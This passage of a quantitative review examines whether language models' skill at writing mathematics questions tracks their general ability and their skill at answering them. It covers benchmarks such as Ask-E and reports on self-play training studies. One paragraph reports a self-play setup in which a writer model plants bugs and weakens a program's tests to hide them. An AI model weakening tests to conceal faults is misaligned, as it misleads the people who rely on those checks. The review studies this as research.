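The appendix shows the writing ratings in a chart without exact values. From best to worst at writing questions, the models are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4. From best to worst at answering them, they are DeepSeek, Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and GPT-3.5. The same four models lead both lists, but DeepSeek and Claude rank first and second at answering and only third and fourth at writing.

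The eight models fall into two clearly separate groups, four strong and four weak, and the strong models beat the weak ones in both roles. That alone guarantees a rank correlation of at least 0.52 between these orders, and the average would be 0.76 if the order within each group were random. The actual correlation is 0.69, so it is no evidence that writing and answering are linked within either group.

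The same problem affects the evidence that the ratings measure real ability. Marro and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with three mathematics contests, but only for answering, and these are not far above 0.76. They report none for writing, which would be about 0.64 to 0.78 if calculated from the order in the chart.

The published win rates also show how much a writer's rank depends on which models answer its questions. The table gives the share of failed attempts at questions by the four strong models.

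| Question writer | Failures by the other three strong models | Failures by the four weak models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 2% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 72% |

Gemini ranks second as a question writer only because the weak models struggled with its questions. The other strong models answered all of them correctly. If only strong models had taken part, Gemini would have ranked last of the four, though the gap to DeepSeek is only three failures in 132 attempts.

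By Ask-E's definition, most of Gemini's questions would be calibrated for many of these pairs. GPT-5.2 answered all 44 questions correctly and GPT-4o only one, so 43 of them separate these two models, even though Gemini wasn't targeting either. A writer doesn't need to judge difficulty precisely when two solvers are this far apart, so a separate skill in targeting would show mainly with pairs of similar solvers.

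Marro and colleagues warn against treating strength at writing questions as a general capability. They say a model that writes harder questions is "not necessarily a better model in any general sense", and that the prompts and other details of the set-up affect how hard the questions are. They are more confident that, other things equal, a model that answers complex questions well is more capable. Pratt and colleagues are much less cautious in interpreting question-writing scores for Ask-E. MathDuels also goes further than Marro and colleagues, giving writing and solving equal weight in its overall rating.

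### How closely the two go together in people

Researchers in mathematics education have studied the same question for decades, calling the two abilities problem posing and problem solving. *Experimental study of learning support through examples in mathematical problem posing* explains why they might differ. A solver has to extract the mathematical structure from information already given, while a poser has to produce the information and fit it together. Learners can struggle to pose the kinds of problems they solve easily.

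Chen, Van Dooren and Verschaffel (2013), in *The Relationship between Students' Problem Posing and Problem Solving Abilities and Beliefs*, tested 69 fifth-grade pupils at a rural primary school in China. The pupils wrote 24 problems based on pictures, tables and short descriptions, and took a separate test of problem solving. The researchers scored the written problems in four ways. These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which take account of the size of the differences between pupils as well as their order:

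| Score for written problems | Correlation with problem solving | Correlation with a general mathematics exam |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Complexity | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Originality | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Variety | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Problem solving correlated at 0.71 with the general exam. Pupils who were good at mathematics were usually better at writing problems, but their exam results predicted how well they solved problems considerably better than how well they wrote them. Part of this difference may come from measurement, because scores for written problems are probably noisier than marks for right answers. Chen and colleagues don't report how consistent each pupil's scores were across writing tasks. If both tests had a reliability of 0.7, for instance, a true correlation of 0.76 would show up as 0.53.

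Cai, Moyer and colleagues (2012) found a more lopsided relationship in older students. Their paper, *Mathematical Problem Posing as a Measure of Curricular Effect on Students' Learning*, covers 390 eleventh-graders in the United States. One task, given to 210 of them, was to solve x + y = 8 and 5x + 7y = 50, and then write a real-life problem that these equations would solve. One student wrote about Jack, who has some nickels, and Jenny, who has some groups of seven pennies. Together they have eight coins or groups worth 50 cents, and the question is how many each has.

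About 11 of the 46 students who solved the equations (24%) wrote a valid problem, compared with about 2 of the 164 who didn't (1%), a correlation of roughly 0.39. Solving the equations was close to a requirement for writing a valid problem, but three quarters of the students who solved them still couldn't write one, or didn't try. Lack of practice is a likely reason, since two thirds of all the students who received the task left the writing part blank. Cai and colleagues suggest that such tasks would be more informative if students had seen them in class before.

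Schooling also seems to affect the link. In an earlier comparison, which Cai and colleagues summarize, Cai and Hwang found a much stronger connection between posing and solving problems among Chinese students than among American students. They suspected that the difference had to do with solving methods, because the American students almost never used abstract strategies. If training can change the connection that much in people, the connection may also differ between language models from different developers.

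None of these studies asked students to aim for a particular difficulty. The closest is a 1986 study by Ellerton, also summarized by Cai and colleagues, in which eight high-ability and eight low-ability children each had to write a problem that their friends would find very hard. The more able children wrote more complex problems. Their task was more like those in MathDuels and The Token Games, where harder is better, than the one in Ask-E, where the more able children might have written problems that were too hard.

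## How much does a correlation with other benchmarks prove?

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, even when the tests have little in common, so a new benchmark will usually correlate with the old ones, whatever it measures. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 between writers' ratings in The Token Games and other benchmarks, or from the claim that Ask-E's calibration rate follows general ability.

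### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people. Scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind them. Statisticians call such a quantity a general factor. A common way to estimate it is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, the usual measure of how much test takers differ. If K tests all correlate at r with one another, the share captured is:

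share = (1 + (K - 1) × r) / K

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 77% if the tests correlate with one another at 0.71. For human test scores, it typically explains 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

For language models it is usually higher. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Most of the table was empty, but 19 models had scores on each of five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. One factor captured 90% of the variance in those scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6%. In that study,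 the average correlation between a benchmark and the factor was 0.81.

A single factor explains the smallest share of the variance in the most varied set of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explains only about half the variance across tests that include video, computer use and games as well as exams. The number of factors also differs between studies. One study of 29 models found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such differences partly to studies that cover too few kinds of test.

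Epoch AI also publishes a running estimate of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It gives each AI model one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty score, so the index can compare models that took different tests.

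Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between individual benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. The ratings for puzzle writing in The Token Games therefore correlate with other benchmarks about as closely as those benchmarks correlate with one another.

### A summary or a cause?

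The general factor could reflect one ability that models use in every test, or it could summarise many separate abilities that happen to rise together. If it is only a summary, it predicts a model's scores without causing them, just as a pupil's average mark predicts each of her marks fairly well.

The simplest explanation for benchmark scores rising together is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five tests. He then compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The factor still captured 77% of the variance in these differences, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive, so progress over time is only part of the explanation. The remaining correlation could still have several causes. Models learn from much the same text, and a developer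 with more money can improve its model on every popular benchmark at once.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

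A second, weaker factor, which is only borderline significant, gives slight support to the contingent view. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. These models do relatively well at tasks on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was thought to prioritise.

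How long the correlation lasts depends on why it exists. If writing good questions draws on general ability, better models should keep getting better at it. If the two have only happened to improve together, a developer could weaken the correlation by neglecting question writing while improving everything else, or by training a mediocre model to excel at it.

Epoch AI suggests testing whether the deep view is right with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. Ask-E is a fair candidate, since few developers are likely to have trained a model to separate two given solvers. A strong correlation between Ask-E scores and general ability would then be evidence for the deep view. But Epoch AI also points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so it is hard to be sure that any task is unusual.

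Krakauer argues that the factor has already begun to weaken. On the five tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers specialising in different abilities. However, those shares correspond to typical correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72, and with only seven models in each group, the correlation between any one pair of tests would often differ by that much by chance. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%. As scores approach the maximum, models differ less and correlations tend to shrink.

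### Two tests that share only the general factor

If two tests each correlate 0.9 with the general factor and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. A correlation of 0.81 between a question-writing test and a science exam therefore does not by itself show that writing questions draws on scientific reasoning.

The partial correlation removes the influence of the general factor. Roughly speaking, it is the correlation one would find among models of equal general ability. For a writing test w, an exam e and the general factor g, the formula is:

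partial r = (r(w,e) - r(w,g) × r(e,g)) / √((1 - r(w,g)²) × (1 - r(e,g)²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.81 - 0.81, so the partial correlation is zero. If the two tests correlated at 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.09 / 0.19, or 0.47. A difference of only 0.09 therefore separates two tests with no link beyond general ability from two that share something else substantial. At 0.75, the partial correlation would be -0.32, meaning that among equally able models, those that write better questions tend to do worse on the exam.

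The 0.9 in this example is realistic, if slightly high. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and its benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Part of that agreement is automatic because each benchmark contributes to the index. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. If benchmarks shared only the general factor, that would imply a typical correlation with the factor of about 0.85.

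In practice, the calculation has to use an index in place of the general factor, and an imperfect index removes too little of the factor's influence. Suppose the index correlates 0.95 with the true factor. The writing test and the exam would then each correlate 0.855 with the index, and their partial correlation would be 0.29 even though they share nothing beyond the general factor. A modest positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence of a special link between the two tests.

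The opposite error can occur when the factor comes from a handful of tests that include the two being compared. After removing the general factor from his five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of -0.24 across the ten. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But when five tests have nearly equal weights, a model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one has to be below average on others. This alone produces an average correlation of about -0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than the average, because competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond general ability.

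No one has published a partial correlation of this kind for a question-writing benchmark. SepaRank has a correlation of 0.94 with an average of other benchmarks, which is an estimate of general ability. This correlation therefore supports the view that SepaRank measures general ability, but doesn't show whether writing questions involves anything more.

### What five models can show, and what fourteen can

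Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. One of these matches a given ranking exactly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. If calibration rates had nothing to do with ability, a correlation of at least 0.9 would still occur by chance in 5 of 120 cases, or about 4%. Two separate swaps of neighbours give a correlation of 0.8, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance in 8 of 120 cases, or about 7%. With five models, a correlation therefore meets the usual 5% standard only if it is 0.9 or higher.

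The correlation of 0.69 between writers' ratings in The Token Games and scores on Humanity's Last Exam is based on only 14 contestants. The usual method for larger samples converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 - r)), adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n - 3), and converts the two results back. This gives a z of 0.85, plus or minus 0.59, and a 95% interval for the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.89. The interval excludes a correlation of zero, but it ranges from surprisingly weak to surprisingly strong for two benchmarks.

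Showing that two tests share something beyond general ability takes many more models. About 36 are needed for the interval around an observed correlation of 0.90 to exclude 0.81, nearly twice the 19 entrants in MathDuels. Even 36 are enough only if each test's correlation with the general factor is known exactly.

All these figures treat the models as unrelated, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If two models are near copies, they will rank next to each other on both tests, and the second model adds little evidence that the tests agree. In the extreme case where 14 models were seven pairs of near copies, there would be only seven independent results, and the interval for a correlation of 0.69 would run from -0.13 to 0.95, which includes zero.

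Large collections of models have the same weakness. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OpenLLM Leaderboard lists thousands of models, most of them adapted from a small set of base models. The study itself used 65 models from 26 organisations, which probably provide more independent information than 65 variants from that leaderboard.

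Comparing related models is still useful because it holds the developer constant. In both the Gemini and Qwen families, the more capable model has the better calibration rate. But if calibration rates were unrelated to ability, both comparisons would still come out this way one time in four.

### Ask-E's writers on an outside index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks in early 2026, puts all five of Ask-E's question writers on one scale. Some of its scores are for different reasoning settings than Ask-E used, so the table shows the score for the closest available setting.

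| Question writer | Setting in Ask-E | Closest index score | Order on the index | Order in Ask-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low reasoning | 57, setting not given | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High reasoning | Between 39 and 51.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | No reasoning | 37.2, probably without reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Low reasoning | 34, setting not given | 4 | 5 |
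| Qwen3.5-4B | No reasoning | 23, without reasoning | 5 | 4 |

The Decoder reports the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's range starts at its score without reasoning, from Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Non-reasoning)*, and ends at 51.5, from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which is presumably its score at maximum effort. Design for Online's *Qwen* doesn't state the setting for its Qwen3.5-27B figure, but the figure is below the 42 that Artificial Analysis gives for the model with reasoning on.

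The two rankings differ by two swaps of adjacent models, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Both swaps are between models whose Ask-E results are not statistically distinguishable. If we group the models into three levels by calibration rate, with one model at the top and two at each lower level, the index agrees with that grouping completely. A random ranking would do so one time in 30.

This correlation somewhat supports the claim that the calibration rate follows general ability, but the support depends on the reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro might score well below 57 at low reasoning. If it fell behind DeepSeek at high reasoning, the rank correlation would drop to 0.6. Flash Lite might also lose points at low reasoning, and if it fell below Qwen3.5-4B, the bottom two models would be in the same order as on Ask-E.

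The scores also have to come from the same edition of the index. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests, and its page for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite now shows a score of 6 instead of 34. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score in June as in February, which suggests the scores in the table are comparable.

### Predicting something that other tests miss

A test has incremental validity if adding it improves predictions made from existing tests. The general factor makes this hard because a few ordinary questions already predict so much.

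Krumdick and colleagues gave 65 models about 110,000 questions from 163 tasks, then used a small number of answers to estimate the abilities of models held out for testing. A program chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, it could predict a model's accuracy on 112 tasks the model hadn't tried, with an average error of less than seven percentage points. The main analysis left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

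When the program also took cost into account, it reached this accuracy with only about 22,000 tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. In Ask-E, each question writer has 1,900 sessions and may use up to 34,000 tokens in each. If the calibration rate predicts only what general ability predicts, Ask-E uses far more tokens than necessary to measure general ability.

Other benchmarks probably leave something for a new test to predict, since estimates based on several abilities were more accurate in the same study than those based on a single one. A test of question writing might be used to predict how well a model's exam papers distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, or how useful its benchmarks are for comparing new models. If two models had equal scores on ordinary tests, the one with the higher calibration rate should do better at these tasks.

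The correlations published in The Token Games allow a rough check of whether writing scores help predict results on other benchmarks once solving scores are known. With the solver's rating held constant, the writer's rating has partial correlations of 0.08 to 0.43 with the four other benchmarks. For the writer's win rate, the range is 0.04 to 0.67. The calculation assumes that the correlation of 0.81 between writing and solving win rates also holds for the ratings and for each subset of models.

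All eight partial correlations are positive, which is weak evidence that question writing adds some information, but only the largest is clearly distinguishable from zero. The solver's rating is also an imperfect measure of ability, so the partial correlations could be positive even if question writing added nothing.

### Models of similar ability

Tests correlate more easily when the models being compared differ widely in ability. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. One test in its collection has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any sensible measure would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

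A stricter check would compare question writers with similar scores on an index. The correlation should still be positive, but it need not stay as high. If two tests correlate at 0.9 across all models, the standard formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of about 0.72 among models with half the spread of general ability, and 0.46 among those with a quarter of it. A drop counts against a test only if it is larger than the formula predicts.

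Ask-E's five writers are poorly suited to this. Their index scores range from about 23 to 57, and only those of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are likely to be close. A better sample would have perhaps 20 models within ten points of one another, from as many developers as possible and all run at known reasoning settings.

### Things a writing score should not follow

A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it should not correlate strongly with things it isn't meant to measure. For Ask-E, these include how well a model keeps to its token limit and whether its writing style suits the solvers. If the calibration rate correlated more strongly with one of these than with mathematical ability, its correlation with general ability would be misleading.

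The most worrying candidate is the usual difficulty of a writer's questions, because a writer can raise its calibration rate without aiming any better. Partial correlation could also help here. Researchers could measure the average difficulty of each writer's questions with a separate group of solvers and check whether calibration rates still correlate with ability when difficulty is held constant. Five writers are too few for this, because the formula for the interval would use 1.96 / √(5 - 1 - 3), or 1.96, and nearly any result would be compatible with zero.

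Developers' habits should not affect scores much either. Epoch AI's analysis found a factor distinctive to Claude models, which shows that scores can depend on the developer as well as on the model's general ability. A similar pattern in question writing might come from a policy of explaining everything clearly, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it commented its programs in SepaRank. One sign would be that one developer's models consistently scored above or below other models with the same index score.

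### When a plain correlation is useful

The ordinary correlation still has some value. Nearly all tests correlate to some extent, so a supposed test of ability that showed no relationship to general ability would need a very good explanation. A broad correlation is therefore a minimum requirement, but a test can meet it despite a single weak result. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, even though both correlate well with other benchmarks.

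The correlation matters more when ordinary tests stop working. If models become better at mathematics than the people who write the exams, there may be no trusted answer key. A question-writing benchmark could then be useful even if it measured only general ability. A partial correlation of zero would not be a problem for this use, because the benchmark would be replacing other tests instead of adding to them.

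Pratt and colleagues likewise designed Ask-E to work without a trusted ranking of the solvers. Comparing the calibration rate with existing benchmarks is a necessary check, but the rate might still fail where no trusted ranking exists, just as a new thermometer that matches an old one at ordinary temperatures might fail in a furnace.

For language models, the check is most useful among the strongest models that ordinary tests can still rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of Ask-E's five writers, led the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026, but by June it was fourth in MEO Advisors' list, behind Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Those three would be the next writers to test.

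## Does training a model to write questions make it better at answering them?

The correlations between question writing and other benchmarks may exist only because newer models are better at nearly everything. Training a model only to write questions can help test this. If the model also gets better at answering questions, the two tasks probably share some skill.

If training a model to write questions made it worse at answering them, that would tell us less than an improvement would. Heavy training on one task often makes a model worse at others, so the drop wouldn't prove that writing and answering questions have nothing in common.

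Pratt and colleagues tested whether training a model to write questions makes it better at answering them, and concluded that the skills transfer. But the improvement was only about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance and from other effects of training.

### How the training worked

Pratt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, one of the two lowest-scoring question writers in Ask-E. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Each step used 256 sessions, with 16 attempts at each of 16 pairs of boundary solvers. A full run took 200 steps, and they did three runs with different random seeds.

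The training sessions were like those in the benchmark but had three trial questions instead of four. A calibrated final question earned a reward of 1.0, one that was too easy earned 0.2, and one that was too hard earned −0.2. The researchers found it helpful to score questions that were too easy above those that were too hard, possibly because unclear questions tend to come out as too hard. A calibrated question also earned a bonus for being unlike other recent questions, and each reply in the wrong format lowered the reward by 0.05.

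To rule out learning from stronger models, Pratt and colleagues used 12 boundary solvers that were no better at mathematics than Qwen3.5-4B. The solvers didn't change during training. The writer's own answer to each final question served as the answer key.

Pratt and colleagues stress that the model received no new mathematics problems and no reward for correct answers, but it still did a lot of mathematics. As in the benchmark, it had to draft a full solution before asking each question, and training reinforced these drafts along with the questions. Each run contained about 200,000 such turns. A question also counted as calibrated only if the model's own later answer matched one of the solvers' answers, which favours questions the model can solve.

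If the model improved at mathematics, it may have learned from practising solutions rather than from judging difficulty. That would be only weak evidence that writing a question includes solving it, because the researchers asked for the solutions.

The answer key also had a flaw. The writer started as Qwen3.5-4B, which was also one of the 12 boundary solvers, so 11 of the 66 solver pairs included a copy of the writer's starting model. If the writer and this copy made the same mistake while the other solver was right, the question still earned the full reward.

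### Is a one-point gain more than noise?

The calibration rate rose in all three runs. Pratt and colleagues then tested the model on problems from AIME and HMMT, two American school competitions, and on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. The model answered each problem eight times. The table shows the average share of correct answers, with changes in percentage points. The standard errors are estimated from the published scores.

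| Test | Problems | Before | After, mean of three runs | Change | Range across runs | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.06% | 67.36% | -0.7 | -1.3 to +0.1 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.17% | 57.22% | +3.1 | +0.4 to +4.6 | 2.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 45.00% | 45.97% | +1.0 | +0.8 to +1.3 | 2.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.91% | 44.90% | +1.0 | 0.0 to +1.6 | 0.6 |

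A model that answers the same problems again will get a slightly different score. If its chance of solving a problem is p, a single answer has a variance of p(1 - p). Call the average of this over all problems v. With n problems, eight answers to each before training and 24 after (eight from each run), the standard error of the change is:

√(v/(8n) + v/(24n)) = √(v/(6n))

The value of v can be at most 0.25, but it is lower here because the model solves some of these problems nearly every time and others almost never. Judging by how many it failed in all eight attempts, v is about 0.1.

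None of the four changes reaches twice its standard error, so none is clearly distinguishable from zero. The gain on IMO-AnswerBench comes closest, at about 1.5 standard errors, while the largest gain, on AIME 2025, is about 1.3. The gain on HMMT amounts to two or three more correct answers out of 240, though it looks steady across the three runs. The standard errors would be larger if they included real differences between training runs.

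Pratt and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.1 points, with gains of 0.7 to 1.4 in the three runs. They describe this as the result for all 550 problems, but the figures match a simple average of the four tests, which gives the 30 HMMT problems as much weight as the 400 from IMO-AnswerBench. If every problem counts equally, the gain calculated from their table is 0.8 points, with gains of 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1 in the three runs. The 0.8-point gain is again about 1.5 standard errors.

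The paper's main argument that the gain is real is that all three runs beat the original model. But it compares all three with a single test of that model. If the original model happened to score low on that test, every run would look like an improvement. Even if training made no difference, the original model would score lowest of the four one time in four.

The number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts shows a similar pattern. The original model solved 406 of the 550 problems, and the trained versions solved 408, 411 and 419. The results slightly favor a small improvement but are also consistent with no improvement. Testing again with 64 answers per problem instead of eight would cut the standard errors by nearly two thirds, without any new training.

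### Systems that also train the solver

Other researchers have reported much larger gains from having models write their own practice questions. This approach is called self-play, after programs that learned board games by playing against themselves.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes small programming tasks and then solves them. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checks the answers by running the code. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 39.8 to 46.8.

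R-Zero, also from 2025, trains two separate copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them, and uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. SPICE, from the same year, bases its questions on documents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these systems on seven mathematics tests in *D²Evo*. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model they started from had an average score of 47.2. R-Zero raised the average to 51.9 after one round of training, but it fell to 50.4 after three. SPICE reached 54.3.

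These gains don't show that writing questions improves solving, because the solver was training too. To separate the two effects, researchers can stop training the writer and measure how much of the gain disappears. In *Absolute Zero*, training only the solver gave an average score of 45.4, so training the writer as well added just 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. In *INFUSER* (2026), the solver did worse in all four test categories when the writer stayed fixed, especially in mathematics. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also found consistently lower scores with a fixed writer.

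But these comparisons measure how much good questions help the solver. A class may do better because its teacher has learned to set better exercises, even if the teacher hasn't become better at mathematics. *INFUSER* and *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* both explain their results this way, arguing that a writer that doesn't change can't keep up with what the solver needs to learn next. *CompassPlay* (2026) builds on this idea by rewarding the writer according to how its tasks would change the solver.

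Self-play can also make a model's questions worse. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that the share of valid questions from R-Zero fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over five rounds. Repairing the flawed questions raised the trained solver's score from 46.5 to 49.9. Ask-E's training used only one cross-check answer per question, compared with the benchmark's three, so it had less protection against flawed questions.

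### What happens when only the writer trains

A few self-play projects have trained a model only to write questions and then tested it, which is much closer to the Ask-E experiment. Their results are mixed.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Its system, OPT-Zero, writes and solves practical optimization problems. In one early example, the task is to decide how many units of two products a factory should make with limited raw material and labour. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.2 on six tests before this training, 69.1 after training only the writer, 75.1 after training only the solver, and 81.6 after training both.

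A 13-point gain is far too large to be chance, but besides writing a question, OPT-Zero's writer must express the problem in mathematical form and supply working code that solves it. Optimization software checks both, and a valid problem with incorrect code earns at most 30% of the full reward. The solver has to produce the same two things, so training the writer covers most of the solver's task.

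Some of the gain may not be mathematical. Full training raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 13.8 to 80.8, which suggests that part of the problem was producing code in the right form.

Zhang and colleagues report the opposite result for a question-writing model that doesn't have to supply a solution. Their model receives an existing problem with its solution and writes a new problem. It is rewarded when the new problem falls in a middle range of difficulty. The same model then trains as a solver, and the two phases alternate for three rounds. The table shows the change in score after each phase, in percentage points, calculated from their published scores. A question counts as usable if the final solver's most common answer agrees with GPT-5.2's.

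| Training phase | Change in mathematics score | Change in share of usable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, writing | -2.1 | +29.6 |
| Round 1, solving | +7.4 | +4.6 |
| Round 2, writing | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Round 2, solving | +1.2 | -0.1 |
| Round 3, writing | -0.5 | +3.2 |
| Round 3, solving | +2.0 | +1.6 |

In the first round, the model became much better at writing usable questions but slightly worse at mathematics. The later writing phases hardly changed its mathematics score. Zhang and colleagues consider the early drop unsurprising because the model was learning to write questions rather than solve them. But if writing good questions depended mainly on being able to solve them, such a large improvement in writing should have brought at least some improvement in solving.

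Zhang and colleagues nevertheless believe that learning to write questions deepens a model's understanding of problems. In support of this, the final mathematics score was 2.2 points lower when the writer and the solver were separate models that shared only the questions. Writing practice could help a model solve problems, or a separate writer could produce worse questions for the solver to learn from because it never practises solving. In their tests, such a writer's own performance in mathematics stagnated or declined.

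*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found a similar decline in software engineering. Training a 32-billion-parameter model only to plant bugs made it worse at fixing real ones. In this setup, the writer plants a bug in a working program and weakens the program's tests to hide it, and the solver has to repair the program. As in Ask-E, the writer loses points if every repair attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

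In the same project, the researchers tried rewarding the writer for any valid bug, whatever its difficulty. The results were nearly as good as with the two-sided target, so aiming for a certain difficulty seems to have added little. They suspect that a single success rate is too weak and noisy a signal for the writer to learn from.

Writing practice helped most in OPT-Zero, where the writer had to supply a checked solution, and it hurt in the two projects where the writer didn't have to solve anything. Ask-E, whose writer drafts solutions that nobody checks, showed a small gain. The projects differ in many other ways, so this pattern only suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the solving a writer does while writing questions. If so, the ability to write questions at a target difficulty, which Ask-E is supposed to measure, may contribute very little.

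### Rewards that carry no information

Even a real gain might not come from writing questions. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this and later work, reports that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse.

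*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model and found the same contrast. It attributes the gains to test problems that were already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On new problems that no model could have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found large changes on tests that Qwen had probably seen, but only a marginal improvement on one less likely to have been in its training data.

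Besides memorization, another possible explanation is that random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This could happen because training methods usually limit how far a single step can change a model, and the limit may work unevenly. For Qwen, those tendencies include reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found this effect too small to matter and reported gains in other model families, and it treats the question as open.

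Some of the apparent progress may also have come from the wording of the prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the original experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details, so the omission may have made the starting score too low.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader explanation based on experiments with OLMo-2. If a prompt already leads a model to do something useful, some random updates will make that behaviour more reliable. When the researchers replaced the questions with random text, the outcome depended heavily on whether the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem. Ask-E's prompts call for a worked solution in every turn, so its training could conceivably improve a model's mathematics regardless of what was rewarded.

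There are reasons to doubt that this explains Ask-E's result. Qwen3.5-4B had already been trained to act as an assistant, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found only marginal gains from random rewards in a Qwen model trained that way. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, where Ask-E's gain was largest. If memorized problems were responsible, the score on AIME 2022–2024, the oldest of the four tests, should have improved somewhat, but it fell slightly. Random rewards can also do harm. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, they drove the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to nearly zero.

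Ask-E's improvement is so small that a one-point effect would account for all of it, though the same effect would be minor in the experiments with random rewards. All four tests also predate Qwen3.5-4B, and *Checking the Checkers* warns that such tests can make any reward look useful.

A direct check would be to repeat the training with the rewards shuffled at random among the 16 attempts at each pair. The model would write as many questions and draft as many solutions as before, but the rewards would no longer depend on calibration. If its mathematics score still rose by a point, learning to write calibrated questions couldn't be the cause. Pratt and colleagues didn't run this control, and they trained only a Qwen model.

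## What is the highest calibration rate a perfect question writer could reach?

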